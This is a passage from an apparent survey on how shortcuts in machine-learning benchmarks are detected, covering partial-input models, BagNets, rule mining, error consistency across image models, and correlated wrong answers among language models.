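On multiple-choice tests, a model can be restricted even further by showing it only the answer options, without the question or image. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option from the options alone. They used the benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained on half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other half.

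| Benchmark | Subject | Options only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions from many fields | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder successor to MMLU | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | An expansion of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions | 34% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 83% | 50% |
| MMMU-Pro | A harder successor to MMMU, with images | 51% | 10% |

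When several options would each be a true answer to some question, knowing the subject isn't enough to pick the correct one from the options alone. A model may sometimes guess the question from the options, but the benchmark isn't meant to test that either. The results are therefore among the clearest evidence of shortcuts in any benchmark still in use.

Several of these benchmarks were attempts to improve on earlier ones. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which lowers chance to 10%, but it used GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional wrong options. The options-only model beats chance by 31 points on MMLU-Pro and by 14 on MMLU, so the generated options apparently differ from the correct answers in ways that a model can learn. In TruthfulQA, a model could find the correct answer among four by looking for the odd one out, so the second version has only one wrong option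 per question. This removes the odd-one-out trick, but Chandak and colleagues' model still scored 83%. MMMU-Pro had even started by removing questions that text-only models could answer.

Training matters here too. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro before any training on the options, and nearly twice that afterwards. All these figures are lower bounds, because a better classifier might find clues that this one missed.

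Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options from multiple-choice questions. In their method, answer matching, the model under test writes its own answer, and a second language model compares it with the correct one. They tested the method on mathematics problems whose answers software can check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the software and 0 is chance, answer matching with a very small second model scored 0.97, and the multiple-choice version of the same problems scored 0.26. On a selection of questions from GPQA Diamond, the scores of then-current models dropped by more than 20% without the options, and the best reached 60%. Shortcuts may not explain all of that drop, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it.

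The method does not work for many multiple-choice questions because they make no sense without their options ("Which of the following..."). Excluding questions that were too vague or had several correct answers removed more than half of the set. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the second model, for instance by giving several answers at once.

Answer matching also removes only the clues in the options. The original VQA benchmark had free-text answers, and a model that saw only the question was right half the time. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Gemma 3, a current image model, kept about three quarters of its free-text accuracy on ordinary visual questions without the images. An auditor therefore has to find which part of an item contains the clues. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) does this by presenting every item four ways: complete, without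 the question, without the image, and with the options alone.

### Small patches of an image

A designer can also let a model see the whole input, but only through a small window, instead of removing a whole part of it. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such models, called BagNets, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and was for years the main benchmark for image recognition.

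A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers. Most of what a ResNet learns about the arrangement of an image comes from filters that cover 3 × 3 positions, combining each position with its eight neighbours. Every further layer of such filters widens the region of the original image that can affect a single value. BagNets replace most of them with 1 × 1 filters, which recombine the values at one position and ignore the neighbours. The few remaining 3 × 3 filters widen the view from 3 pixels to 5, then 9, 17 and 33. The steps grow because the network also reduces the resolution along the way, so that neighbouring positions lie further apart in the original image. Brendel and Bethge built versions that stop at 9, 17 and 33 pixels. The rest of the calculation is the same in all three:

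1. The network turns each square patch into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its content.
2. A linear classifier converts the list into 1,000 scores, one for each class. At this point every patch has its own opinion about what the photograph contains.
3. The network averages the scores for each class over all patches.
4. A final step turns the 1,000 averages into probabilities.

The average is the same wherever the patches are, so the model cannot use their arrangement. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

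The scores below are top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. Random guessing would score 0.5%. With 17-pixel patches, each covering about 0.6% of a photograph 224 pixels wide, the BagNet scored 80.5%, the same as AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made deep learning popular. With 33-pixel patches it scored 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, an ordinary network of the time.

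In 2019, a model could do well on ImageNet without using the overall shape of objects. Whether its clues were shortcuts depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. A flamingo's beak is a perfectly good clue if the purpose is to test recognition by any visible property, but it is a shortcut if researchers take a high score as evidence that a network can recognise objects by their shape. Other clues would be shortcuts in either case. For example, the BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people like to be photographed holding the tench they have caught. Brendel and Bethge found this by looking at the highest-scoring patches for each class, which was possible because each patch contributes separately to the result.

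*Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (Pawlowski and Glocker, 2019) extended BagNets to three-dimensional brain scans. A network whose view was limited to cubes with 9-millimetre sides identified a person's sex correctly in 83.2% of cases, and one with a view of 177 millimetres did so in 80.9%. The test set contained only 131 people, so the difference amounts to three people and means little, but the small view was evidently enough. Accuracy in predicting sex is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything about the large-scale anatomy of the brain. For age, the wider view reduced the average error from 5.53 years to 3.86. These results don't show that the networks used a shortcut, since fine tissue structure may really differ with sex and age.

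### Simple rules and phrases

A third way to restrict a model is to reduce each item to a few features that researchers choose. This lowers accuracy somewhat but makes the shortcuts easy to read. On VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on features such as the kind of object in the question and the average size of that kind of object in the other answers. It scored 43.0%, about as much as their language model. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of its success came from the average for that kind of object. Dishwashers, for example, vary little in size. The score fell to 38.8% when all the questions about a scene were kept together in either training or testing, so part of the original score had come from seeing other questions about the same scene.

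Dancette and colleagues searched for rules in the second version of VQA. They reduced each training item to the words in the question, the objects that a detection program had found in the image, and the answer. Then they looked for combinations of words and objects that often came with the same answer. One rule is to answer "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training questions it applied to and 99% of the 291 new ones. The search produced about 1.1 million rules, about 90% of which combined words with objects. Together, the rules answered 42.3% of new questions correctly, almost as many as the question-only neural network.

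That score is harder to interpret than the success of a question-only model, because someone who sees a racket and answers "tennis" has looked at the image and usually understood the question. Dancette and colleagues count the rule as a shortcut because it ignores word order and position. It therefore still answers "tennis" when the question is about the sports field in the background, where the correct answer is soccer. Whether the other 98% of its answers were illegitimate depends on how much understanding the benchmark is supposed to require.

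Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, had a stronger reason to suspect a shortcut. They studied 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal. Models had to predict whether the claimant won, lost or had some other outcome, using a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. In real use, the prediction would come before the decision, but these summaries came from the published judgments, which judges write after deciding and partly to justify the decision.

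The best model only counted the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. It reached a macro-F1 of 62.3, a score out of 100 that gives each of the three outcomes equal weight. Always predicting a loss would score about 22 with this mix of outcomes. Two employment law specialists who saw the same texts scored about 51. As with VQA, a simple model beat people at a task they should have been better at, though it also had 32,000 examples to learn from.

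Watson and colleagues then had a language model mark the phrases that might give away the outcome, such as "claimant failed to", and it marked 200 of the 5,000. A model trained on only those phrases scored 56.1, and one trained on the rest scored 61.6. Watson and colleagues conclude that giveaway phrases are enough for good predictions, but that useful legal information remains when they are removed.

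Both conclusions depend on the list of 200, which is rather unreliable. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, the language model's labels matched the professor's on 53% and the candidate's on 67%. One of the marked phrases is "unauthorised deduction from", which names a type of claim that everyone would know about before the hearing. Some of the 56.1 may therefore be legitimate. The 61.6 may in turn be partly illegitimate, because the remaining 4,800 phrases come from the same summaries and may contain subtler traces of the decision. Using documents written before the hearing would settle the question, but researchers can rarely get them.

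### Do full models ignore the rest of the input?

Despite these results, there is evidence that flexible models use the rest of the input. When Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote SNLI premises, the full model usually changed its answer correctly.

Srikanth and Rudinger repeated the experiment on a second dataset, in which a model receives a premise, a hypothesis and a new piece of information, and predicts whether the new information makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For instance, if a man is sitting in a restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. A model that saw only the new information scored 65%, where chance is 50%, and one that saw everything scored 82%. They then rewrote 300 hypotheses so that the correct answer was reversed. The full model was right about 75% of the time on these. A model that also received the whole text but only counted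 words and short phrases was right 24.3% of the time, and 16% of the time on the rewritten SNLI items. The comparison is a little unfair, because they had picked items that either this model or the partial-input model originally got right, but it gives an idea of how a model that depended on surface clues would do.

Older results support the same conclusion. Gururangan and colleagues gave three full models the SNLI test items that their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The best model scored 72.7% on these items, compared with 93.4% on the items the classifier had got right. They took the gap as a sign that the full models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis. They may be right, but it is difficult to see how a model could score 72.7% on such items without using the premise.

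In other datasets, the full model does ignore the rest of the input. *NepOOC-M* (2026) tests whether models can detect captions, in Nepali and English, that misrepresent a news image. Every image appears with both a true and a misleading caption, so a model can't tell which is which from the image alone. It can from the caption alone, since a text-only model reached a macro-F1 of 94.65, compared with 94.56 for the corresponding model with images. When the researchers swapped the test images among the items or replaced them with black squares, at most one of the full model's 228 predictions changed.

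The difference may depend on how much a model can still gain after learning the shortcut. On SNLI, a model that sees only the hypothesis scores about 70%, so learning to use the premise can still improve accuracy a great deal. On NepOOC-M, a model that sees only the caption scores nearly 95%, so a model has almost nothing more to gain during training from using the image. If this explanation is right, a partial-input score close to the full score should cause much more concern than one that is merely above chance. VQA is in between. An ordinary model tested by Dancette and colleagues scored 33.9% on the questions that all their rules got wrong, compared with 63.5% overall. Those questions may also be harder for other reasons, but such a large drop suggests that the model had learned something like the rules.

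Swapping the hidden part of the input, as in NepOOC-M, takes little effort and can be done on any trained model without new labels. If the predictions stay the same, the model is clearly not using that part. If they change, the model is using the image in some way, though perhaps only to detect a racket. To find out whether it uses the image or premise correctly, researchers need new items with known answers, which Srikanth and Rudinger had to write by hand.

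## If very different models agree, is a shared shortcut the reason?

Neural networks with very different designs often get the same items right and the same items wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to an error consistency of roughly 0.6. Mania and colleagues wanted to explain why researchers could reuse the same test images for years without misleading themselves much, so they measured the similarity but did not test its causes.

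If different models agree mainly because they use the same shortcut, high agreement is itself a warning sign, and an auditor could look for shortcuts without using restricted models.

### The shared-shortcut hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Twenty-four of the models were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The others included vision transformers, networks trained on unlabeled images, and networks trained on up to 940 million images. Twelve of the image sets contained photographs degraded by changes such as added noise or lower contrast. The other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.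 For comparison, 90 people saw the images for a fifth of a second each and chose among 16 categories, such as chair or dog.

On the sketches, most of the models made very similar errors, whatever their architecture or training objective. People's errors were also similar to one another, but differed from those of most models. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, and that a more flexible architecture changes little because it can use those shortcuts too.

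They derived two predictions. Two different architectures trained on the same data should agree more than two copies of one architecture trained on very different data. A ResNet-50 should also agree more with another flexible model than with BagNet-9, which sees only 9 × 9 pixel patches. The table gives the error consistency between a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and four other networks.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
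|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on the same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| A vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

All ten differences go in the predicted direction, but some are very small. On silhouettes, changing the training data had almost no effect (0.71 against 0.67). On cue conflict images, BagNet-9 agreed with ResNet-50 nearly as much as the transformer did (0.44 against 0.48). Geirhos and colleagues suggest that BagNet-9 may be flexible enough to learn a similar rule for these images, but say it is also possible that "the hypothesis is wrong".

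The result for edges (0.41 against 0.32) is not very convincing either, because the edge set, like the silhouette set, has only 160 images. Klein and colleagues found a confidence interval 0.2 wide for 400 items. If the width shrinks with the square root of the number of images, it would be about 0.3 for 160 images and 0.1 for the 1,280 cue conflict images. All three small differences could therefore be noise.

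The large differences are harder to dismiss as noise, but unequal accuracies could explain part of them. To take invented accuracies, if ResNet-50 recognised 50% of the sketches and BagNet-9 recognised 20%, their kappa could be at most 0.40, and the observed 0.31 would be fairly high. Similarly, a network trained on stylised images presumably recognises them much better than one that has never seen any. If their accuracies were 90% and 40%, which are also invented figures, kappa could not exceed 0.14, and the observed 0.09 would be more than half the maximum.

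### Shared data can teach more than shortcuts

Even without these problems, the two predictions would not show that the shared feature is a shortcut. Models also learn the intended feature from their training data, so training one of two networks on different pictures could reduce their agreement even if neither used a shortcut.

The comparison with BagNet-9 may even count against the hypothesis. BagNet-9 can use only small local clues such as texture, which are among the likeliest shortcuts on ImageNet. If ResNet-50 and the transformer relied on the same clues, BagNet-9 should make many of the same errors. Its low agreement with ResNet-50 on most image sets suggests that ResNet-50 and the transformer share something BagNet-9 cannot compute. That could be a shortcut that covers a larger part of the image, or it could be the object's shape. The results on cue conflict images fit a shared texture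 shortcut fairly well, because a network that relies on texture should make the same errors as BagNet-9 on these images, and BagNet-9's agreement with ResNet-50 is highest there.

The hypothesis also assumes that training data influence a model's errors more than its architecture does, and later studies give mixed support for this. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks on identical images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour. The two networks learned to label different features, such as the shape and the digit, or features that partly or fully overlapped. The more the labels overlapped, the more similar the networks' internal representations became. In other experiments, sharing more of the training images had the same effect. But both networks in a pair always had the same architecture,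 so these experiments can't show whether architecture or data matters more. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found that architecture was the main predictor of similarity among image models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that training data mattered more than architecture among models of molecules and materials.

All three studies measured internal representations, and networks with different representations can still make the same errors. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compared the errors of 69 networks that estimate distances from a single photograph. The errors clustered partly by training dataset, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the most accurate networks also made similar errors despite differences in architecture and training.

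### Other reasons for agreement

There are at least four other explanations for agreement between different models, and each can be tested against a shared shortcut.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over a shared shortcut |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is near its ceiling | Raw agreement is high but kappa is low |
| Some labels are wrong | Agreement falls once people correct the labels |
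| Some items are easy and others hard for any model | Agreement is just as high in data that contain no shortcut |
| The models share the intended feature | The models stay right when the suspected shortcut changes and the intended feature does not |

The ceiling explanation, that models agree because they are nearly always right, is the easiest to rule out. High accuracy can explain high raw agreement but not a high kappa, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Near the ceiling, kappa tends to be too low in small samples, and it is exactly zero if one model is perfect. When two models are this accurate, their shared successes reveal little about how they work, and Geirhos and colleagues argued in *Beyond accuracy* that the few errors are the most informative items.

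Wrong labels seem to explain little of the error that models share. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, but Meding and colleagues found that these labels accounted for a small part of the images that every model got wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the same explanation for language models that estimate numerical quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing those items changed the models' average error by only 5.3%.

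### Trivial and impossible images

Image difficulty is a much stronger alternative explanation for the agreement. Meding and colleagues trained variants of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changing one thing at a time, such as the optimiser, the order of the training images or the architecture. Whatever they changed, error consistency with the original network stayed at around 0.7. Two networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet also agreed strongly. Their agreement doesn't rule out a shared shortcut, since both halves would contain it.

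Across 13 such networks, 48.2% of the test images were "trivial", meaning every network got them right, and 14.3% were "impossible", meaning every network got them wrong. If all images had been equally difficult and the networks independent, fewer than 1% would have been trivial and almost none impossible. Meding and colleagues then compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a BagNet and a transformer trained on images with captions. When one model per image was allowed to differ from the rest, 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% impossible. The models could differ substantially on the remaining 42.5%.

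When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images from the test set, the error consistency of many pairs of models fell close to zero. They concluded that the agreement comes from the mix of very easy and very hard images. But they had selected the images using the answers of the same models whose agreement they measured. With only two models, removing every image that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements, so error consistency could not be above zero. With 11 or 13 models, this effect is weaker but doesn't disappear. Selecting the images with one group of models and measuring agreement in another would be a better test.

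Calling an image easy also doesn't explain why it is easy. A photograph of a cow on grass may be trivial for every model because of the grass. Geirhos and colleagues suggested studying whether the many trivial images in ImageNet lead models to use the same shortcuts.

The best evidence that difficulty can make models agree without a shortcut comes from an artificial dataset that Meding and colleagues made from random noise. Its 100 classes differed only in how much pixel brightness varied. Each class varied slightly more than the one before, so neighbouring classes became harder to tell apart as the variation increased. The feature that defined the classes was the only one that predicted the label, so there was no separate shortcut to find. Different networks still agreed about as much as they did on ImageNet. High error consistency between different models is therefore not enough to show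 that they share a shortcut.

In real photographs, people can see some of what makes an image difficult. When Meding and colleagues showed people one trivial and one impossible image, they picked the one that was harder for the networks 81.4% of the time. The networks' average accuracy was 61% when the object was presented normally and 34% when it was presented very oddly. This supports the difficulty explanation, but a normal presentation may also include the usual background, such as the hands of an angler holding a tench.

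An auditor might adjust for difficulty by estimating how hard each item is and checking whether the models agree more than that predicts. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that this adjustment can hide the excess agreement the auditor is looking for, because a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. With m models, an item can produce 2ᵐ patterns of right and wrong answers. If the baseline can assign each pattern its own type of item, on which each model is certain to succeed or certain to fail, it reproduces the data perfectly without any link between the models.

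This can happen with simple baselines too, as Jo and colleagues found when they trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty random forests, which learn in similar ways, seemed to agree no more than item difficulty would predict, because Jo and colleagues had estimated difficulty from the forests' own answers. The excess agreement appeared only when they added other kinds of model. Similarly, if every model in a set uses the same shortcut, items will look easy where the shortcut works and hard where it fails.

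### Testing for a common shortcut directly

More informative tests change the images and check whether different architectures respond in the same way. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) did this in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* using spatial frequencies, the wave patterns that add up to an image, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture. For each class, they searched for a small set of frequencies that was enough for a network to recognise it. In each of six stages, they sampled many random selections of 60% of the remaining frequencies and kept the selection on which the network did best, which left about 5% at the end.

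For the class "window screen", a small ResNet recognised 66% of the complete images and 94% of the images reduced to the selected frequencies. A larger ResNet and a vision transformer showed a similar pattern. This is stronger evidence of a shared shortcut than a high kappa, because it identifies a feature that is enough for several architectures to recognise the class. A fourth model, which combines convolutions with a transformer, also used such frequencies but recognised the complete images better, so it had evidently learned other features as well.

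One remaining objection is that the texture may be a legitimate clue, since a fine mesh is arguably what makes something a window screen. Another is that the score counts only pictures that really show window screens. If the filter made every picture look like a mesh, a network that answered "window screen" each time would score 100%. Wang and colleagues' results on other test sets are better evidence that the models depend on these frequencies. On photographs with noise or blur, which mostly preserve texture, the models did better on classes with such frequency patterns than on other classes. On paintings, cartoons and toys, where the usual texture is missing or different, they did worse on those classes than on the others. If the models had relied mainly on shape, the order would probably not have reversed.

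However, different models do not always find the same shortcuts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) ranked images by how likely a shortcut was to mislead a given model and selected the top 20%. Pairs of independently trained models shared between 26% and 53% of their selected images. Two random selections would share 20% on average, so the lowest overlap is only slightly above chance.

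### What agreement with people adds

People are a useful addition to a model set because they have not been trained on the benchmark and so could not have learned its hidden regularities. Geirhos and colleagues found that models agreed with one another but not with people. Items that are hard for everyone cannot alone explain this pattern. Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to the results and confirmed that people agree more with one another than with the models, although most differences between similarly ranked models could be noise. The gap persists in newer vision models, whose error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025).

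However, models and people can differ for reasons other than a shortcut. The models may share a weakness or be better at something. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). Language models had the opposite order, with 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on the images. The people and the models answered partly different questions, so only the order is comparable. The reversed order is no reason to suspect shortcuts in the mathematical questions, since the models may just be good at mathematics.

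Agreement with people doesn't prove that a model has the intended ability either. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared answers to 160 problems about finding the likeliest explanation. People were right 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, and 48.7% on those that at least three quarters failed. The paper argues that such shared errors suggest the models reason about the problems instead of remembering the answers. The errors are evidence against simple memorisation, but the same superficial clue might mislead both people and models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and language models more or less accurate, even when the problem seemed to require the same knowledge as before. If people also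 rely on familiar wording, a model can make humanlike errors while using a shortcut.

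## How does the choice of models change what is found?

A set of models can reveal a shortcut only if at least one of them uses it. Models can differ in their input, architecture, training objective, pretraining data, size and training settings. Some of these differences change a model's errors far more than others, so ten different models may still make similar errors.

### How much variety each difference adds

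Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained or collected 82 image models and compared them with a ResNet-50. Their main comparison uses the 50 models that classified between 74% and 78% of ImageNet's test images correctly, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the results. For each pair, they measured the share of images that exactly one of the two models got right.

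| How the other model differs from the ResNet-50 | Number of models | Images only one of the two gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting values only | 1 | 8.5% |
| Training settings | 26 | 8.5% to 11.3% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3% to 14.7% |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5% to 12.8% |
| Training data | 4 | 12.5% to 23.0% |

Two ResNet-50s trained from different starting values differ on 8.5% of the images. Replacing the second with a vision transformer, the most different of the 17 architectures, raises this to 14.7%. Replacing it with ALIGN, a Google model trained on web images and their captions, raises it to 23.0%, the highest of any model. The corresponding error consistencies are about 0.77, 0.60 and 0.37. Changing the architecture alone therefore adds less than half as much variety as switching to ALIGN.

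The order in the table is less certain than it looks. Only two models represent a change of objective, and the results for both fall within the range for architectures. The effect of data is also hard to isolate, because ALIGN and CLIP, a similar model from OpenAI, differ in objective as well as data. A transformer trained with ordinary labels on a larger version of ImageNet differed from the ResNet-50 on only 12.5% of the images, so more data of the same kind may not help much.

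Results also depend on whether a model has trained on the benchmark's own labels. ALIGN can classify a photograph without such training, by comparing it with the names of the classes. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to train a simple classifier on ALIGN's features, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 84.7%, and error consistency with the ResNet-50 rose from 0.37 to 0.47. The model may have learned ImageNet's categories better, or it may have learned regularities peculiar to that dataset. An auditor can look for such regularities by running a model in both forms and starting with the images it classifies correctly only after the training.

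The models' differences were also easier to interpret when their training data differed. CLIP was better on classes of human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 was better on classes from nature. Models that differed only in architecture showed no such pattern, so comparing them gives an auditor little to investigate.

### Planted shortcuts in three architectures

Architecture matters more when it determines whether a model can easily use a particular shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a shortcut to four datasets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects). The shortcut was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels, about 2% of a digit image, whose position indicated the class. They trained convolutional networks, transformers and multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks), and tested them with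 and without the square.

Accuracy was nearly perfect with the square and fell sharply without it. The drop was largest for the transformers, smaller for the perceptrons and smallest for the convolutional networks. This order was the same on all four datasets, although the paper shows the size of each drop only in charts.

A transformer normally receives positional encodings, numbers that indicate where each piece of the image belongs. In a follow-up with the same title, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) also tested transformers without these encodings. They report in the results section that these transformers resisted the shortcut nearly as well as the convolutional networks, but they write in the abstract that the same transformers were especially prone to it. The claim in the results section is more plausible, because a transformer without positional encodings has little information about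 where the square is.

The ranking may partly reflect how well each architecture learns the real task. Every model scores almost 100% with the square, so its drop is roughly 100% minus its accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a transformer trained on ordinary images would reach 70% and a convolutional network 90%. Even if training with the square did not lower either accuracy, the transformer would show a drop of about 30 points and the convolutional network about 10. A fair comparison would subtract these drops, but neither paper describes training the same networks without the square.

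The architecture most susceptible to a shortcut is the most useful one for auditing a dataset. A transformer that relies on the white square reveals a problem that an auditor might miss by testing only a convolutional network that is less susceptible to it. Comparing transformers with and without positional encodings would also indicate that the shortcut involves position.

### Training settings

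Suhail and Sethi also found that high learning rates, which make each training step change the parameters more, led to larger drops without the square in all three architectures. They suggest that a fast-learning model settles on the easiest pattern before it has explored others. Longer training also increased reliance on the shortcut.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, reached the opposite conclusion across several datasets, architectures and optimisers. One possible reason is that the white square in Suhail and Sethi's data indicated the correct label for every training image. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of high rates to training items that a model relying on the shortcut would get confidently wrong, and Suhail and Sethi's data had none. If this explanation is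 right, the effect of the learning rate depends on how reliable the shortcut is, which an auditor does not know in advance. Trying both a low and a high rate takes little extra work and avoids guessing.

### Searching for the decisive part of the input

Withholding part of the input gives an auditor the most control, but someone has to choose which part to withhold. Wang and colleagues avoided this choice by using a search to find the decisive spatial frequencies.

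How a search divides the input affects what it finds. An earlier method removed one frequency at a time and measured how much worse the model performed. In tests on ten ImageNet classes, it found frequencies that let a small ResNet recognise at least 60% of the images for two classes, zebras and Siamese cats. Wang and colleagues tested frequencies in combination and found such sets for six classes. For oxen, the ResNet recognised 2% of the images using the earlier method's frequencies and 90% using those found by Wang and colleagues.

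The amount of searching also affects what is found. Searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes took 198 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for the earlier method. On a smaller dataset, Wang and colleagues tried a search with 70 candidate sets instead of 15,000. This search was about 200 times faster and found most of the weaker shortcuts, but it missed stronger ones, so a search that finds nothing may have been too short.

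Of the four architectures tested on ImageNet, the network that combines convolutions with a transformer had the most classes affected by frequency shortcuts. It was still more accurate than a ResNet-50 on noisy, blurred and otherwise degraded photographs (57.7% against 48.9%), and about equally accurate on ordinary ones. It had also learned other features, so the number of shortcuts a model can use doesn't measure how much else it has learned.

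### Earlier training and size

Earlier training changes which features a model can easily use, which can make it rely on a shortcut that other models ignore. *DiagViB-6* (2021) tested this with images in which properties such as shape, texture, size and position could vary separately. Models had to predict one property while others were correlated with it. When that property was position, only a ResNet-50 that had already trained on ImageNet used the others as shortcuts. The paper's explanation is that ImageNet rarely requires a network to use an object's position, so the features the ResNet-50 had learned partly ignored position and made it harder to predict.

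More varied pretraining doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that models ranging from a ResNet-50 to large, broadly trained ones associated a watermark with ImageNet's "carton" class. Adding a transparent watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average and by 26.7 points for the ResNet-50. Some of that drop may have occurred because the watermark covered part of the picture. The watermark would have seemed much less important if the set had contained only the models least affected by it.

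There is less evidence on model size. *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (2022) found shortcut learning in vision transformers of several sizes, especially the simpler ones and those trained on small datasets. Suhail and Sethi expect larger models to have more capacity to exploit shortcuts, but they did not test this. Both could be right, because a small model may depend on an obvious shortcut when it can learn little else, while a subtle shortcut may need a large model to find it. Liu and He's experiment on telling image collections apart is consistent with this, since a tiny network did well but larger ones did better. Small models are a useful first check because they take little compute, but when one finds no shortcut, that is weaker evidence that none exists.

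### Language models with the same wrong answers

Variety is also hard to find among language models, even though different companies develop them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

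Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 2.2 points more agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more. Models with different names may not really be different, since a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

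Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Ordinary error consistency counts two models as agreeing if they are both wrong, even when one chose B and the other C. It also ignores confidence, so that a model with 51% on the correct option looks very different from one with 49%. Their measure corrects both problems. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, the observed agreement is

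c_obs = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o), summed over the options.

The expected agreement, c_exp, is the agreement expected from two independent models that put the same average probability on the correct option as the models being compared and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. The final step is the same as for kappa. This measure is better than error consistency for finding shortcuts, because a shared shortcut should lead models to the same wrong option.

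However, models can agree more as they become more accurate without using more shortcuts. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors will be on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both know the subject will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

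Choosing models from different families (different developers' product lines) helps somewhat. Three studies measured the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of language models to judge product labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations.

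| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixture of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SynthAVE | 0.53 | 0.34 |
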